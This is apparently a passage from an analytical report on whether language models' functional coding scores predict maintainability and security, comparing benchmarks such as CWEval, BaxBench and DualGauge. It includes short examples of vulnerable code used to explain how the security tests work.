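These zeros reflect the tasks. A contest program typically reads numbers or text, computes an answer and prints it. It rarely opens files, runs system commands, checks passwords or queries a database, so it has little to attack. The SQL injection in `find_user`, for instance, could not occur without a database, so a model that always writes such queries unsafely would still have no vulnerabilities recorded on LiveCodeBench.

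Data like these cannot show whether the functional score predicts security. If every model has zero findings, the values do not vary and the correlation coefficient is undefined. A test requires tasks in which a model could write unsafe code.

### What goes into the maintainability index

The maintainability index dates from 1992, when its inventors calibrated it on large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Several versions exist. Radon uses this one:

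MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)

L is the number of source lines and G is the total cyclomatic complexity. V is the Halstead volume, a measure of size based on the number of operators and operands in the code. C is the percentage of comment lines, which the formula treats as an angle in degrees and converts to radians.

The terms of the index have very unequal effects. Ten additional branches lower it by 1.3 points. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points, and the larger volume lowers it further. Going from no comments to 10% comments raises it by 17.6 points, whether or not the comments explain anything.

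This matters when comparing models, because they differ widely in how much they comment their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working solutions to hard problems had an average maintainability index of 66.72, compared with 40.70 for DeepSeek-R1-0528's. The programs were similar in length, averaging 39 and 42 source lines, but Gemini wrote 17 comment lines per program and DeepSeek wrote almost none. At these averages, the comment term adds about 24 points to Gemini's index and less than 2 to DeepSeek's, which explains most of the 26-point gap.

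Passing programs also had somewhat more comments than failing ones, which may partly explain their higher maintainability index. Radon's documentation calls the index "very experimental" and advises taking it less seriously than the tool's other measures.

Different static measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared working code from 20 models with human solutions to the same tasks. Fifteen of the models scored better than the humans on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index.

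### Whether fewer findings mean easier changes

The value of static analysis as a measure of maintainability depends on how well its findings track the effort it takes to understand and change code, which it doesn't measure directly. Researchers have compared the findings with expert opinion, the later history of the code, and how quickly or successfully people and models changed it.

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) used expert ratings of 304 Java files from five open-source projects. At least three experts from a pool of 70 professional developers rated each file. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hard-to-maintain file as worse than a randomly chosen maintainable one, where guessing would give 0.50.

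| Measure | Probability of ranking the two files correctly |
|---|---|
| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Maintainability index (Microsoft's version, without comments) | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time | 0.86 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time relative to file size | 0.60 |

Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, a competitor of Sonar that Tornhill founded, so they have an interest in SonarQube doing poorly. However, counting lines of code, which is free, did as well as their own product.

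SonarQube's relative measure did badly because it penalises small files. One five-line class received a D on a scale from A to E for three minor findings, although the experts considered it maintainable. Issue density has the same weakness, since it also divides by length. The third step in the analysis of the 73 models therefore removes the effect of length, the property that best matched the experts' judgement. However, the line count worked best with a cut-off of 275 lines, and even the longest solutions in the detailed figures averaged only 89. By that standard, nearly all the programs are easy to maintain, and the differences between models may be too small to matter.

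The link is even weaker in the history of real projects. In *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019) followed 33 Apache Java projects in six-month steps. They compared classes with at least one SonarQube issue to classes with none, using Cliff's delta, which is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 or −1 if the groups do not overlap. Classes with issues had slightly more later changes per line, with a delta of 0.06. The delta for later faults was 0.005. Huang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that SonarQube's findings are meaningful "even if imperfectly", which is a generous reading of such small effects. However, the number of changes is a poor measure of effort, because developers may change a well-written class often when users keep asking for new features.

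Working time is a more direct measure of maintainability. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2012) hired six developers for three to four weeks each to work on four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. A plug-in recorded how long each developer spent on each of 298 files. The 12 code smells examined had only limited effects on the time, and the researchers recommended keeping code small instead. According to *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a later analysis of the same data separated reading, searching, editing and navigating, and found that smells hindered editing and navigating more than file size did. Both results are tentative because the study had only six developers.

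Two experiments from 2026 tested whether static measures predict how well AI agents can build on existing code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same follow-on task on two working versions of a program, one written by a human and one by an agent. They analysed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on only one version. Differences in the versions' complexity and size did not predict which version that was. Differences in how they checked inputs or handled errors predicted this better, such as when the agent-written version silently returned a default value where the human code raised an error. Such differences raised the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human version by a factor of 1.83.

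In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 619 later tasks that started from agent-written code that passed all earlier tests. None of six structural properties, including complexity and the number of changed lines, predicted which tasks an agent would fail when starting from this code but could solve when starting from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so a moderate effect is still possible.

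Some evidence favours static measures. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) asked language models to restructure programs without changing their behaviour. After a Qwen model restructured them, 81% of the programs that CodeScene's metric rated as healthy still passed their tests, compared with 72% of those it rated as unhealthy. The gap was 10 to 11 points for two other models, but for Claude Sonnet it was under three points and not statistically significant.

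The choice of rules also matters. *Follow Your Nose* (Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson, 2021) tested 151 smells from the tool CheckStyle on 31,687 Java files and found that fewer than 20% of the smells behaved as if they might cause lower quality. Files with none of these were 50% more likely to be of high quality. A total that weights every finding equally doesn't separate these more useful smells from the rest.

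*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured maintainability another way, by changing the requirements and testing whether the code could be adapted. Several models solved programming problems, and the researchers then altered each problem, for example by requiring a different input format. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, had to adapt every solution, so differences in the results should come mainly from the original code. The researchers were also promoting their own code-generation system, which performed best on this test.

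The researchers published both the original functional scores and the success rates after the change for six ordinary models, so the correlation between them can be calculated. It is +0.94 on APPS, a collection of problems of mixed difficulty, but −0.44 on CodeContests and +0.10 on xCodeEval, two sets of harder contest problems. With six models, only the first is statistically significant. Even that result may partly reflect correctness rather than maintainability, because GPT-4o-mini is more likely to succeed when it starts from a working solution, however readable the code is.

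## Testing whether working code is also secure

To find out whether the functional score predicts security, researchers need tasks with more opportunities for security flaws than the contest problems used in the 73-model comparison. They also need to test each program for both correctness and security, because a program that does nothing can be free of vulnerabilities.

### Why the same program has to pass both kinds of test

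A model could remove the SQL injection from `find_user` by deleting the query and always returning an empty list. No attack on that version would succeed, but the function would be useless. Many older evaluations measure security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so this version would get full marks for security without lowering the model's functionality score.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested four methods meant to make language models write safer code and found that such methods can remove a vulnerability by breaking the program. In one case, they asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that fills a list of files with random numbers. Its program worked but let an attacker reach folders outside the intended one. With one of the methods, CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import lines and the first line of the function.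 Another method, PromSec, turned 63 of the same model's working but insecure programs into secure ones that no longer worked. In 92% of these cases, it had simply removed the vulnerable code.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a security score can depend on the way security is measured. The methods it examined included SafeCoder, which trains a model further on examples of safe and unsafe code. A SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, made ten attempts at each of 67 Python tasks. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, rated 64.8% of the expected 670 programs as secure, but only 3.0% passed tests that check both function and security.

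Another 37.0% of the expected programs did not run. CodeQL flagged only 8.7% of the expected programs, so at least three-quarters of the programs that did not run must have counted as secure.

The 3.0% is so low partly because the underlying model is weak. To separate that weakness from SafeCoder's effect, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, tested a CodeLlama-7B model with and without SafeCoder. SafeCoder's developers had measured security and function on separate benchmarks, and reported much more secure code with no loss of function. On tasks that test both, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4% with SafeCoder, and the share that were working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, 55% were insecure without SafeCoder and 52% with it. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations instead of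 writing them safely.

### What static analysis misses

The following function checks whether a link leads to a company's own website before the program sends a user there:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse

def is_ours(url):
    return urlparse(url).hostname.endswith("example.com")
```

The function correctly accepts `https://shop.example.com` and rejects `https://other.org`. But it also accepts `https://evilexample.com`, an address that anyone could register to steal passwords. Adding a dot, so that the function checks for the ending `.example.com`, fixes this.

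CodeQL's rule for this type of mistake searches for a few common ways of comparing text, including `endswith`. Peng and colleagues show that the rule catches two unsafe versions of such a check, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a safe version.

Dai and colleagues measured such errors by inspecting a sample of programs by hand. They found 21 vulnerable and 21 safe programs and compared these verdicts with those of three static analysers and two language models:

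| Checker | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | Safe programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

Llama found every vulnerability only because it flagged every program as vulnerable. CodeQL never raised a false alarm but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The sample is small and comes from one model with one security method, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

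The analysers can also give conflicting results about which code is more secure. For two models, code treated with PromSec scored as less secure than before with Bearer but more secure with Bandit. SonarQube was not in this comparison, but Sonar's vulnerability counts also risk depending on the choice of scanner. If a scanner misses some weaknesses more often than others, models that tend to produce those weaknesses will look more secure than they are.

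### CWEval: two sets of tests for one function

CWEval avoids this problem by running each program. Peng and colleagues wrote 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWE types. Each task asks for a single function.

The researchers first wrote each task's description, which includes the function's inputs and outputs and often some examples. Each task involves an operation that can introduce a security flaw, such as redirecting a user to an address that the user supplied. The description never mentions security and avoids words like "safe", because many people don't mention security when they ask a model for code. The researchers also kept the tasks simple, so that a model's code should be insecure far more often than it fails to work.

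Next, they wrote the two sets of tests. The functional tests compare outputs with expected values, as HumanEval does. The security tests run the function on an attack input and check for harm, which may not show up in the output. A time limit detects denial-of-service weaknesses, where a short input keeps the program busy for a very long time. For C programs, an address sanitizer reports any access to memory outside the permitted area. The SQL injection test checks whether the attack changed the data.

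Finally, the researchers checked the tests by writing at least two solutions to each task. One had to pass every test, and another had to pass all the functional tests but fail at least one security test. For `is_ours`, the version with the dot would be the secure solution and the version without it the insecure one. The pair shows that the vulnerability is real and that a programmer can avoid it without giving up any functionality.

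### BaxBench: attacking a whole application

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to web backends, the parts of applications that run on a server and answer requests from the internet. Each task is to build one of 28 applications, such as a forum or a shopping cart, in one of 14 frameworks, which are standard toolkits for building such software. This gives 392 tasks in six programming languages.

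One of the applications is a calculator. The model receives a formal description of the requests the calculator must answer and writes the whole program. The benchmark starts the program in an isolated environment and sends it the expression 3 + 4 − 2. The program counts as correct if it returns 5 and passes the other functional tests.

The exploits run next. A quick way to write a calculator in Python is to pass the user's text to `eval`, which runs any text as code, so the first exploit sends a command instead of a sum and checks whether the server runs it. Another sends 10**10**10, a number so large that computing it could exhaust the server's memory. Other exploits inspect what the application has stored, for example by searching its database for poorly protected passwords. The tests use only the application's public interface, files and database, so the same exploit works on a program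 in any of the six languages.

Security experts wrote BaxBench's exploits by hand and refined them using programs written by GPT-4o and by humans. On average, the exploits for each application cover 3.3 types of weakness. A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives them all may still be unsafe, so BaxBench's figure for secure code is an upper limit, as is CWEval's.

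### The joint score and the conditional vulnerability rate

Suppose that a model writes n programs for a task, that c of them pass the functional tests, and that b pass both the functional and the security tests. Peng and colleagues calculate the joint score, func-sec@k, with the formula for pass@k, putting b in place of c:

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

They then average it over all tasks. The functionality-security gap is pass@k minus this joint score at the same k.

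In the same notation, with both sums running over all tasks, the conditional vulnerability rate is

v = Σ(c − b) / Σc

In *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, Ren (2026) defines the FSC rate as the share of working programs that are insecure. Ren excludes programs that don't work because the share of insecure programs among all programs depends on both how often the model's code works and how often its working code is unsafe. Ren also recommends always reporting the FSC rate with the functional score, since a model with a low rate may hardly ever produce a working program.

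For k = 1, the three measures are linked by a simple equation. C(n − b, 1) is n − b and C(n, 1) is n, so the joint score for a task is 1 − (n − b)/n, or b/n. The functional score is c/n in the same way. Let J and F be the averages of these two scores over all tasks, with the same number of programs for each. Then J/F is Σb/Σc, which equals 1 − v. So

J = F × (1 − v)

and the gap, F − J, is F × v.

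Suppose 4 of 10 programs work and 1 of those 4 is secure. The share of programs that work (F) is 0.40, the share of working programs that are vulnerable (v) is 0.75, and the share of all programs that both work and are secure (J) is 0.10, which equals F × (1 − v). This equation does not hold when k, the number of programs sampled, is greater than 1. With k = 3, pass@3 is 0.83 and the joint score, which is the chance that at least one of the three programs both works and is secure, is 0.30, whereas 0.83 × 0.25 is only 0.21. The joint score for k = 3 is also of little use to most teams, because it is useful only if somebody can tell which of the three programs is secure.

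F is one of the two factors in J, so the two can be correlated even when F doesn't predict whether working code is secure. Suppose that half of every model's working code is insecure. J is then exactly half of F and their correlation is +1, but a working program from a higher-scoring model is no more likely to be secure.

Dai and colleagues found something close to this when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, using the three static analysers to judge security. GPT-4o had a functional score of 60.4%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-3.5, and a joint score of 37.7%, compared with 32.2%. But the conditional vulnerability rate was nearly the same, at 38% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o's higher joint score came entirely from writing more code that works.

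The joint score counts only code that both works and is secure, so its correlation with the functional score is partly built in. Testing whether stronger models write safer code requires comparing the functional score with the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working solutions that are vulnerable.

### The correlation on BaxBench and CWEval

The table shows Vero and colleagues' results for all but the weakest of their eleven models. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

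| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Gap (points) | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% | 31 | 50% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 24 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% | 21 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 34% | 22 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 23 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 19% | 21 | 53% |
| Codestral | 28% | 14% | 14 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 25% | 12% | 13 | 52% |
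| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 9% | 13 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 9% | 11 | 55% |

A small gap does not mean that a model's code is secure. Qwen2.5 72B has the smallest gap only because so few of its programs work, and more than half of its working programs are insecure.

The correlation between the functional and joint scores is +0.98. (The coefficients in this part are new calculations from the published scores.) Most of this correlation arises because the joint score equals the functional score multiplied by the secure share of working code. The functional scores differ by a factor of three, while the secure share only ranges from 41% to 63%, so the functional score largely determines the joint score.

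The correlation between the functional score and the conditional vulnerability rate is −0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to −0.29. Models that solved more tasks tended to leave vulnerabilities in a smaller share of their working code. The correlation is almost the same in CWEval, at −0.79 for the nine models that Peng and colleagues compared using 100 programs per task. Both correlations are statistically significant. For those nine models, the functional score also has a correlation of +0.95 with the joint score.

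These figures are clearer evidence than Sonar's data that better models write safer code, but the effect is modest. For each ten-point increase in functional score, the share of working programs with a vulnerability falls by about three percentage points on BaxBench and about four on CWEval. Even the best model on each benchmark left a vulnerability in about 38% of its working programs.

The pattern also depends on including weak models. Among the four BaxBench models that scored 56% or more, o1 has the highest functional score and by far the highest conditional vulnerability rate. Buyers usually choose between the top models, whose scores are close together, so the overall trend is of little use to them.

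Both correlations use the functional score on security-relevant tasks, which a buyer is unlikely to see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed more than 92% of HumanEval but only 56% of BaxBench. A score on short exercises like HumanEval's could be a weaker predictor, because doing well on the security-relevant tasks may depend partly on knowledge of databases, files and user input that HumanEval hardly covers.

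The models' working programs also come from different tasks, which complicates the comparison. A strong model solves hard tasks that a weak one fails, and those tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities for attack than the easy ones. Comparing conditional vulnerability rates only on tasks that every model solved would remove this difference.

### DualGauge: many security tests for each task

In *DualGauge* (2025), Patir, Guo and colleagues at the University at Buffalo tested ten models on 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript. Each task is described in plain English, with no function name or prescribed inputs, and has several functional tests and several security tests. Each model wrote one program per task in each language.

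Pathak (2025), in *DUALGUAGE*, reported that GPT-5 with medium reasoning solved 45.42% of 287 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, but only 5.99% once its programs also had to pass the security tests. That is a conditional vulnerability rate of 87%. In the current version, GPT-5's Python score falls from 38.6% to 14.8% when the security tests are included, a rate of 62%. The researchers changed the task set and the language models that run and judge the programs between versions, so the lower rate does not mean that GPT-5 improved. GPT-5 still has the highest joint score of the ten models in every language.

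The results are low partly because a program has to pass every test for a task. GPT-5's Python programs passed 72.7% of the individual security tests, but only 34.5% of the programs passed all the security tests for their task. Adding more tests to each task would lower the second figure even if the code stayed the same. Comparing a joint score of 15% on DualGauge with one of 37% on BaxBench therefore doesn't show which set of models is safer.

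DualGauge's functional score also partly measures whether a model guesses the expected format. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures and found that 14 had the wrong output format or interface, such as an unexpected wrapper around the answer. The underlying computation was usually correct.

A language model, GPT-5 nano, classifies each attack as successful or unsuccessful. This task is easier than the one that the two models did badly on in the test by Dai and colleagues. Those models had to find vulnerabilities by reading code, whereas GPT-5 nano is given the attack, a record of what the program did and the outcome that the attack must not achieve. Patir and colleagues compared its classifications with human labels for 307 cases and found precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.89. They then simulated the effect of such errors on the ranking 2,000 times, and the top model stayed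 first almost every time. GPT-5 nano was less reliable on SQL injection and code injection, although the sample contained only five or six cases of each.

The correlations are weaker than on BaxBench and CWEval:

| Benchmark | Models | Functional score and joint score | Functional score and conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 10 | +0.98 | −0.78 |
| CWEval | 9 | +0.95 | −0.79 |
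| DualGauge, Python | 10 | +0.79 | −0.21 |
| DualGauge, C++ | 10 | +0.90 | −0.62 |
| DualGauge, JavaScript | 10 | +0.90 | −0.64 |
| DualGauge, earlier version | 10 | +0.77 | −0.47 |

With ten models, a coefficient is significant only if its absolute value exceeds 0.63. Among the DualGauge results in the last column, only the JavaScript coefficient meets that threshold, and only barely. Every coefficient in that column is negative, which is some evidence of a real tendency, but the four DualGauge rows share many tasks and models, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

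The correlation in Python is weak mostly because of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest functional score (17.8%) but also one of the lowest conditional vulnerability rates (63%). Without Haiku, the correlation would be −0.84. There is no good reason to exclude it, but the difference shows how much one model can change a correlation based on only ten.

### Results for the models of 2026

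BaxBench's original models are now old. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models from different companies on the BaxBench leaderboard were then GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder 480B. The researchers also built 40 new applications in case models had seen the old ones in training. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, tests and exploits. Their system kept an exploit only if it succeeded against a vulnerable program and failed against a repaired copy.

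Results on the new tasks followed the same general trends as those on BaxBench. On BaxBench's own applications, the automatic exploits matched or outperformed the experts' exploits, which means some programs in the original results were less secure than they seemed. One of the five researchers also works for Snyk, which sells security scanners.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested BaxBench's 28 applications in a single Python framework, FastAPI. Without any security instructions, 26 of the applications worked, and 17 of those withstood every exploit. The conditional vulnerability rate was 35%, close to the best results in the original paper, although a far larger share of the applications worked. But FastAPI is a popular framework, and models do worse in less common ones. With only 26 working applications, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 19%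 to 54%.

A larger study from July 2026 tested four recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report gave them 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The CyberSecEval tasks require short pieces of code, and the SusVibes tasks require changes to open-source projects that once contained a real vulnerability. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, initiated and paid for the study. The company benefits from evidence that AI-generated code needs checking, but The Weather Report says it had full control over the study's design and conclusions.

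The models solved 83–95% of the tasks. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 24–36% of all answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx gives the same 24–36% as a share of the working answers only. Either way, the share of working answers that contained the flaw was somewhere between 57% and 76%.

That rate is higher than on BaxBench, but the tasks were chosen to provoke a particular mistake, so it is weak evidence about everyday code. The test is also lenient because it checks only for the intended flaw and ignores any others. Peng and colleagues found that the static analyser CyberSecEval was built on flagged only 562 of the 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable. If Kabanov used the same analyser to judge the new programs, the results for short pieces of code would contain similar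 errors.

### When the ranking changes

On BaxBench, the model with the highest functional score was no longer the best choice once security counted. OpenAI's o1 ranked first on function but fourth on the joint score for function and security, six points behind o3-mini. This may matter more to a buyer than correlations between scores.

The difference in security between these two models is probably not due to chance alone. Half of o1's roughly 243 working programs were insecure, compared with 39% of o3-mini's 239. If every program were an independent trial, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. But the 392 tasks are variations on only 28 applications, and a model that misunderstands one application may repeat its mistake in all 14 frameworks, so the result is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent programs.

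The order changed much less on CWEval. The five models with the highest functional scores also had the five highest joint scores, in the same order. Gemini 1.5 Flash, sixth on the functional score, switched places with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was eighth.

DualGauge's Python results show a similar pattern. The top five models kept their ranks when scored jointly on function and security instead of function alone, while Codestral dropped from sixth to last and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from last to seventh. In JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest functional score, at 24.3%, and GPT-5 was third at 20.0%. GPT-5 came first on the joint score, with 8.0% to Opus's 7.0%, a difference of about three of the 307 tasks.

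Some reversals also disappear when researchers revise their benchmark. In the earlier version of DualGauge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second on function but sixth on the joint score, behind the smaller Haiku 4.5. Pathak took this as a sign that training models to complete tasks does not reliably make their code secure. In the current version, Sonnet outscores Haiku on both measures in all three languages.

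In one of Kabanov's two tests, the model with the most working code ranked last of the four for security. This could easily happen by chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top model for working code would rank last for security one time in four, and the chance of seeing this at least once in two tests would be 44%.

### Working and broken programs from the same model

These results compare models. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a program instead needs to know how much safer it is likely to be if it has passed its functional tests.

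Patir and colleagues also report the share of all programs, working or not, that passed every security test, so their scores can be used to calculate separate pass rates for working and non-working programs. In Python, 38% of GPT-5's working programs passed the security tests, compared with 32% of its programs that failed a functional test. Working programs passed more often for all ten models. On average, 27% of working programs and 19% of non-working programs passed the security tests.

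Programs that pass the functional tests are slightly more likely to be secure. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since simple tasks are easier to solve both correctly and securely. But on average, 73% of a model's working programs were still insecure, so functional tests can't replace security tests.

*The Security of LLM-Generated Code*, a master's thesis from the City University of New York (Gonzalez Ayala, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion with a less reliable method. Three leading models wrote a total of 4,800 pieces of code from 100 security-related prompts, each given in eight human languages and two styles of phrasing. Correctness and security were moderately correlated.

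Language models assigned both scores in that study. A model that gives tidy code high marks for both correctness and security would make the correlation look stronger than it is, while random errors in either score would make it look weaker. Dai and colleagues found errors large enough for either effect to matter when language models judged security by reading code.

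## Whether newer and larger models write more secure code

On BaxBench and CWEval, models with higher functional scores left vulnerabilities in a somewhat smaller share of their working code. But *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an earlier benchmark from Meta, reported that models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often. This result is still the best-known evidence that improving models' coding ability makes their code less secure, but it depends heavily on how the paper measured coding ability.

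### How CyberSecEval reached its result

The researchers wrote 189 static-analysis rules covering 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. They ran these rules over a large collection of open-source code and turned the insecure lines they found into two kinds of task. In one, the tested model is given the ten lines before the insecure line and continues the code. In the other, it is given an English instruction that a language model wrote by describing the original code. The researchers then use the same rules to check the tested model's answer.

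Bhatt and colleagues gave these tasks to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the rules flagged 30% of the answers. In a hand-labelled sample, 96% of the flagged answers were insecure, and the rules caught 79% of the insecure ones.

The study measures coding ability with BLEU, a score for how closely one text matches another, rather than with functional tests. It compares each model's code with the original open-source code, which the researchers chose because it is insecure. Suppose the original programmer copied some text with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits into the space reserved for it. A model that also writes `strcpy` fails the security check but matches the original better than a model that passes by copying the text safely. The choice of measure therefore creates part of the negative relationship between "coding ability"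 and security.

Bhatt and colleagues introduced the BLEU score because a model that writes unusable code may still do well on the security check. They suggest that models better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure coding practices in it. That may be true, but CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which they call the most capable coding model they tested, fits the trend badly. It gave insecure answers 25% of the time, less than the average for all seven models.

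Later benchmarks that run the code on attack inputs have not reproduced the finding. But they compare different models at one point in time, and a team deciding whether to upgrade needs a comparison of successive versions of the same model.

### Two studies of successive versions

Two university groups have followed model families over time, both using CWEval. Neither group asked the models to write secure code.

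*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) covers four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. The 12 models wrote 14,280 programs in total, ten each per task. In the main results, a model succeeds at a task if at least one of its ten programs does (k = 10).

| Family | First and last version | Joint score of the last version | Gap of the last version (points) | Change in the gap since the first version (points) |
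|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.0 | −21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 | −12.9 |
| Llama | Llama 3 (70B), Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 25.2 | −1.9 (not significant) |

Functional scores were already close to 90% for the first versions and changed little, so nearly all the change in the gap comes from security. Cannavale and colleagues put the improvement of the two proprietary families at about five points and call it "practically marginal", but that is roughly the effect of the first upgrade alone in each family. Over all four versions, the gap narrowed by more than twice as much for Claude and more than four times as much for GPT. The paper's title is accurate for Llama but too pessimistic for Claude and GPT.

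In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum published a larger study of 32 models from seven families. Two families, from Google and OpenAI, are proprietary. The other five, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the models. The researchers tested three successive versions of each family's flagship, plus smaller, cheaper "compact" models where a family offered them. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 programs across all models.

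The next table gives the change in each flagship's functionality-security gap since the first version, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Family | Middle version, k = 1 | Newest version, k = 1 | Middle version, k = 50 | Newest version, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* | −18.1* | −14.8* |
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |
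| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* | −11.4* | −16.0* |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* | −0.2 | −8.5* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* | +3.6* | not significant |

The columns for k = 1 apply to a developer who accepts a model's first answer. In them, every family's newest flagship has a narrower gap than its first flagship, though Google's change could be due to chance. The joint score also rose in every family. The newest flagships still have gaps, which range from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

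The columns for k = 50 show whether a model can produce a secure solution at all in fifty attempts. By this measure, the middle versions from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot did worse than the versions before and after them. Qwen's middle version, Qwen 3 Coder, is specialised for programming. It was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined in detail. It was also the only one of the three that does not reason before it answers, so specialisation may not be the cause.

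The size of the changes is hard to compare between families, partly because OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six. The first OpenAI and Google flagships also answered immediately, whereas their successors reason first. Reasoning can't explain all of the progress, though, because all three DeepSeek flagships ran without it and their gap still narrowed by 9.4 points.

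Some of these models may also have seen CWEval's tasks during training, because CWEval is older than most of them. That could make the newer versions look safer than they are.

### The Google case

Of the seven model families, Google's had the largest gain in security at k = 1, but its gap barely changed. The published figures below, given per 100 programs, show how both happened between its first and newest flagship models. The gap for Gemini 1.5 Pro is calculated from the newest model's gap and the change since the first version.

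| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs (functional score) | 69 | 94 |
| Working and secure (joint score) | 38.3 | 66 |
| Working but insecure (gap) | 30.7 | 28 |
| Insecure share of working programs (conditional vulnerability rate) | 44% | 30% |

At k = 1, the gap equals the functional score multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate. The functional score rose by a little over a third and the vulnerability rate fell by a third, so the two changes nearly cancel. If the rate had stayed at 44%, the gap would have widened to about 42 points because the newer model writes more code that works.

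The gap is therefore a poor measure of progress on its own. It measures only how many insecure programs a team would receive if it sent 100 requests and kept every program that worked. Upgrading from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro reduced that number by about three.

Most teams, however, need a certain amount of working software and keep asking until they have it. To get 100 working programs from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a team would need about 145 requests, and 44 of those programs would be insecure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would need about 106 requests, and 30 of the 100 would be insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate measures this improvement directly.

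The joint score rose the most, by almost 28 points, but only half of that rise came from the lower vulnerability rate. If that rate had not changed, the increase in working programs would still have raised the score from 38 to 52.

Comparing only the first and last versions isn't enough for someone deciding on the latest upgrade, because the gap can narrow and then widen again. Google's gap narrowed to about 24 points with the middle version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then widened by about four points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's fell from about 30 points for GPT-4o to 10 for GPT-5, then rose to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The significance tests compare each version only with the first, so they do not show whether these later increases are more than chance.

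### Flagship and compact models

A company's compact model usually costs less and runs faster than its larger one, and its functional score may be nearly as good. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 pairs of compact and larger models, each at k = 1 and k = 50. The gap did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, and it was wider for the compact model in eight of the other nine.

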